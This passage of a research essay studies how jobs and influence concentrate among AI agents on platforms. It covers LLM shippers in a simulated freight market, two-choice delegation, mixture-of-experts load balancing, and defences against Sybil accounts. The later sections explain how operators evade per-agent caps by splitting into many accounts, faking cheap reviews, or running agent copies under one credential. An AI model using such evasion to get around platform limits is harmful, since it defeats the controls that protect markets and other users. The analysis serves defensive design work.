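On the first day, one carrier received as many as 38 of the 50 first choices, or 76%. In a given market, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all favoured the same carrier. The agents had not yet seen one another's choices, so this concentration came from shared preferences rather than copying.

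After that, ratings favoured the incumbents, since a carrier gets reviews only if someone uses it. Congestion worked against them, because full carriers turned loads away and became more expensive, so shippers tried others. Limited capacity also directly weakened the incumbents' ratings advantage, since a carrier with room for three loads a day can collect only about 100 reviews in a month, however many shippers want it.

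Congestion was stronger in most runs. The top three carriers' share of first choices fell from 79% on the first day to about 42% at the end of the month, compared with 18% under random choice. In one run, the favourite's share fell from 74% to about 12%. The overflow gave work to newcomers without ratings, although theories of reputation predict that such newcomers stay unrated because nobody tries them. One carrier with a true reliability of 0.90 started with a rating of 0.25 from four unlucky reviews. It carried 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84.

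This correction raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved their surplus, the value of a delivery minus its price.

Ezaki and colleagues also slowed the price changes, from 10% of the gap in the formula to 5% and 2%. The favourite's share of first choices fell more slowly but still ended at 15% to 17%. The carriers that began without ratings carried 160 loads at the slowest setting, compared with 196 at the normal one. They conclude that rejected loads caused the work to spread among carriers and that prices only affected how fast it spread. But prices still changed a lot in these runs. Even at the slowest setting, an average carrier that received 37 requests in a day would raise its price by about 21% overnight under their formula. Runs with fixed prices would separate the two causes better.

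### What the platform shows

The researchers then tried four changes to what the platform showed or which models the shippers used. The table gives the top three carriers' share at the end of the month. (The figure for the unchanged market averages ten runs, while the 42% above comes from five of them.)

| Change | Top three carriers' share |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Show each carrier's remaining capacity | 29% |
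| Mix models from three companies | 41% |
| List carriers in a fixed order instead of shuffling them | about 42% |
| Show a popularity score | about 44% |

Showing agents the remaining capacity was the only measure with a clear effect. It cut concentration by about a third and more than doubled shippers' surplus, from 0.19 to 0.41. Agents could see which carriers were filling up and avoided them, so they did not crowd onto the same carriers on the first day. The combined surplus of shippers and carriers also rose, from 0.63 to 0.76, because far fewer loads were left behind, so the shippers' gain was not just a transfer from carriers.

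Each of the other changes was tested in only five runs, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Mixing models probably did little because the models favoured the same candidate. The weak effect of the popularity score fits the earlier network experiments, where popularity mattered less once agents had other information about the candidates.

The number of carriers on each list also affected concentration. When GPT agents saw a random selection of up to ten carriers, the top three ended with 26% to 31% of first choices. Their share was 40% with 15 carriers on the list and 43% with all 20. Among Gemini agents, the top three's share reached 51% with the full list, while among Claude agents it stayed between 25% and 31% at every list length.

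Longer lists increase concentration mainly because more shippers see the favourite. It appears on 15% of lists with three carriers and on every list with 20. Shippers who saw it chose it 57% of the time on the shortest lists and 14% of the time on the longest. Multiplying these figures gives the favourite about 9% of all first choices with short lists and 14% with long ones. A short random list therefore limits the favourite's share, much as a cap does.

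This experiment doesn't show the downside of such measures, because unreliable carriers got worse reviews but delivered just as well as reliable ones. In a market where bad agents produce bad work, a short list would hide the best agent from most customers, and showing capacity might send them to a worse one. The missing link between quality and deliveries may also explain why replacing the ratings with the carriers' true reliability made no detectable difference to concentration.

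The market also didn't always correct itself. In some runs, the top three carriers still had more than 60% of first choices at the end. A market for AI agents may correct itself even less, since the operator of a popular agent can often run more copies instead of turning customers away. New agents would then miss out on the overflow customers who gave newcomers their first reviews in these runs.

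### Two acceptable delegates

In liquid democracy, people can vote on an issue themselves or delegate their vote to someone else, who can pass it on in turn. The German Pirate Party adopted such a system in 2010, and a few "super-voters" accumulated enormous voting weight. According to *Der Spiegel*, one member's "vote was like a decree" although he held no party office.

Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*, reject a cap on any voter's weight because people who can't delegate to a super-voter who has reached the cap can copy that voter's ballot instead. The super-voter keeps the influence, but it is no longer visible. Copying would be even easier for AI agents.

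They propose instead that each delegating voter name two people they trust. The system then chooses between the two to keep the largest weight as small as possible.

In the model used to test this idea, members join one at a time. Each newcomer delegates with probability *d* to an earlier member picked at random, and otherwise votes in person. Newcomers in this version don't prefer popular delegates, but delegates with more votes are still more likely to gain new ones, because delegations form chains. If 30 of the first 100 votes end up with A, a newcomer who delegates to a random member has a 30% chance of adding to A's weight. This is the proportional feedback of the Pólya urn, except that new voters keep arriving.

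With one delegate each, the first voter's expected weight grows in proportion to *t*ᵈ, where *t* is the number of members. If half of them delegate, it is about 113 votes after 10,000 members and 1,130 after a million. If everyone who delegates names two people and the lighter one gets the vote, the largest weight is only

log₂(ln *t*) + a bounded amount.

The first term rises from 3.2 to 3.8 as the group grows from 10,000 members to a million.

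The reason is the two-choices principle. Suppose someone drops a million balls into a million boxes, each time picking two boxes at random and putting the ball in the emptier one. At most half of the boxes can hold two or more balls. A box gets a third ball only if both picks already hold at least two, which happens at most a quarter of the time, so at most about 1/4 of the boxes hold at least three balls. The fraction is squared with each additional ball, giving 1/16 for at least four, 1/256 for five and 1/65,536 for six. If the person picked only one box each time, a box with many balls would be as likely to get the next one as an empty box.

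The benefit comes from comparing the two delegates' weights. When Gölz and colleagues had the system pick one of the two at random instead, the result was no better than with a single delegate. Naming more than two delegates added little.

They also simulated groups of 5,000 in which newcomers preferred popular delegates. Naming two people helped almost as much when the reinforcement exponent was 1 or less. It didn't help when the exponent was 2, where 99% of those who delegated named the same person twice. These results come from theory and simulation because the researchers couldn't get the Pirate Party's data under privacy rules.

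Delegation may not always need an added limit on concentration. An earlier proof showed that delegation can concentrate power so much that a group finds the right answer less often than it would by voting directly. In response, *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern and Halpern, 2021) proved that under other, arguably more realistic rules for choosing a delegate, the concentration very probably stays limited.

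On a platform for AI agents, a customer could name two agents that can do a job, and the platform would give it to the less busy one. Unlike the damper that weakens links from a favoured type of agent, this rule doesn't require the platform to know which agents are reliable, because the customer has accepted both. The rule doesn't help newcomers that no customer names.

### Load balancing inside a single model

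Engineers already control similar feedback inside mixture-of-experts language models. Some layers of these models contain many small sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Unlike agents, the experts have no instructions or memory of their own, and the developer trains them together as parts of one network.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) found in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that routers settled on the same few experts. The favoured experts trained faster, so the router chose them even more often. With 256 experts and no correction, the busiest had 17.8 times the average load.

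In one mixture-of-experts model, adding training penalties for uneven loads across experts cut the busiest expert's load to 1.14 times the average. It also improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 39.8 to 35.6. Concentration was harmful here because the neglected experts never got the training that would have made them useful. *OLMoE* (2024) describes such experts as "dead weights", but adds that forcing the model to use all its experts about equally limits its flexibility.

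Developers can also set a hard limit on how many tokens each expert processes. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a common choice is twice an equal share. This leaves at least half of the capacity idle and still doesn't prevent overflow. Tokens above the limit go to the next-best expert or skip the layer. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) found that a model must avoid dropping tokens to benefit from specialised experts.

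They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. Balancing the load within each article forced the router to send Korean text to experts that might have specialised in German. Their main finding was that balancing over many articles at once let experts specialise while keeping them all busy. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) reports the same advantage in larger models. For agents, this suggests capping an agent's share of all jobs rather than its share of each kind of job, so that the best legal agent can still do most of the legal work.

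A newer method balances load without changing the training objective. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds a bias to each expert's score when the router selects experts. After every batch of text, the bias goes down by a small fixed step if the expert was busier than average and up if it was less busy. In a model with a billion parameters, the busiest expert's load was 4% above average with the bias, compared with 72% with a balancing term, and perplexity was slightly better, at 9.50 instead of 9.56. One leading developer currently uses this bias plus a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within a single sequence of text, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

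In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) made the size of each bias adjustment depend on how far the expert's load was from average. An expert's bias then reflects its total excess load so far, so past selections make it less likely to be selected again, which is the opposite of cumulative advantage.

They also measured how much balancing hinders a model when it has to learn something new, by training a finished model further on computer code.

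| Balancing method | Busiest expert's load above average | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on earlier text | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 583% | 2.19 | 7.23 | 50% |
| Balancing term | 443% | 2.19 | 7.21 | 49% |
| Bias, fixed steps | 101% | 2.19 | 7.36 | 46% |
| Bias, variable steps | 90% | 2.19 | 7.39 | 46% |

All four versions learned code equally well, but the two with the most even loads forgot more of what the model already knew. Hou and Yurtsever suspect that balancing sent code to experts that held other knowledge and overwrote that knowledge. So balancing did little harm or even helped while experts were still learning their roles, but did more harm once they had specialised.

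Developers of such models have a great advantage over people who run platforms for agents, because they set the number of experts, whereas an agent on a platform may be able to open a second account.

### Four accounts under one cap

An agent's operator can often get around a cap by opening more accounts. If a platform limits each agent to 5 jobs, an operator with four accounts can hold 20. The accounts may all run the same model with the same instructions, so the extra ones cost almost nothing. Security researchers call such accounts Sybils.

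Splitting pays under any rule that gives large holdings less than proportional weight. Suppose a platform weights each agent by the square root of its completed jobs. An agent with 100 jobs has a weight of 10. Four accounts with 25 jobs each have a weight of 5 apiece, or 20 together. In general, if weight is the number of jobs to the power *b*, dividing the jobs equally among *m* accounts multiplies the total weight by

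*m* to the power 1 − *b*.

With *b* below 1 this is more than 1, so splitting helps. Splitting makes no difference at *b* = 1 and hurts above 1. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) reaches the same conclusions about rules for dividing blockchain rewards. Participants can gain by splitting under square-root shares, but not under proportional shares or shares based on squares. Shares based on squares do, however, reward participants for joining forces.

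Designers face a dilemma because, in the urn models, shares even out only if the exponent is below 1, and in that range an operator can increase its total weight by splitting its record across accounts. If each account holds one job, the operator's total weight is proportional to its number of jobs, as if the exponent were 1.

Several other dampers have the same weakness. If ten agents share the 10% of jobs that a platform assigns at random, each gets 1% of all jobs. If the operator of one agent opens nine more accounts, it controls 10 of the 19 accounts and gets about 5.3%. Equal starting credit also rewards extra accounts. Under the two-choices rule, if an operator spreads its work evenly over four accounts, each account looks only a quarter as busy as the operator is.

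Real capacity limits and congestion prices are harder to evade, because they depend on resources rather than registered identities. If a carrier in the freight market registered as four companies sharing the same lorries, each would have a quarter of the demand and a quarter of the capacity, so the ratio of demand to capacity, and therefore the price, would stay the same. Decay applied to a proportional rule is also neutral to splitting, because it shrinks every account's record by the same factor.

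Splitting is already common where accounts are cheap. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering and reviewing agents on blockchains. By mid-May 2026, more than 170,000 agents had registered on the three blockchains it covered. The top 1% of owners held 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum, 54.9% on Base and 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. Some large owners are platforms that register agents for others, and most registrations are not working agents. Still, a cap on each agent would do little to limit an owner with hundreds of them.

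Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probable Sybils. Without their reviews, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no valid reviews. The test looks for accounts that received their first money from the same source, so it may also flag some independent users. The median cost of faking a review is 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

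### Tying agents to owners

The direct solution to split identities is to cap owners instead of accounts, so that four accounts with the same owner count as one. This requires knowing who owns each account. But *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that controls for interacting agents depend on.

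*SAGA* (2025) describes a security system in which only users can register agents. If an agent copies itself, the copy can't register and has to work under its parent's identity and limits. This would stop an agent from using copies to get around its cap. A user could still register several agents, so the platform would also need a limit per user.

A valid identity doesn't show how many programs are using it. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that an operator can run hundreds of copies at once with the same credential and use them to inflate votes or reputations. Limiting how fast each identity can act makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

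People can prove that they are distinct through biometrics or social ties, but *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that neither method works for programs that anyone can duplicate. It suggests that a uniqueness test for agents might rely on model fingerprints, statements from operators or deposits, and concludes that no current standard can guarantee that AI voters are distinct. A deposit discourages operators from splitting their identities only if it costs more than an extra account brings in, and rich operators can afford more deposits than poor ones.

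*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits losses without counting identities. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to each other, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough unused capacity connects the payer to the recipient. Suppose honest agents have extended trust to a group of fraudsters through two links, worth $10 each. The fraudsters can invent thousands of identities and declare unlimited trust in one another, but honest agents can never have more than $20 at risk, because every payment to the group has to cross one of those links.

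This proposal has been tested more directly than the others. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype and attacked it with up to 10,000 artificial identities on a network derived from real Ethereum transactions. Losses stayed within the limit, and approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents. They did not test it in a live market.

The system limits how much money fraudsters can take, but not how much influence an honest agent can gain. It may even strengthen early leads. A new provider has to pay for its first link, and it gains more trust from customers who have paid for its service and rated it well. An agent with many satisfied customers can therefore receive larger payments from more people, which makes the next customer easier to win. Making records expensive to fake protects a market against split identities, but it also raises the amount an honest newcomer must spend to build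 one.
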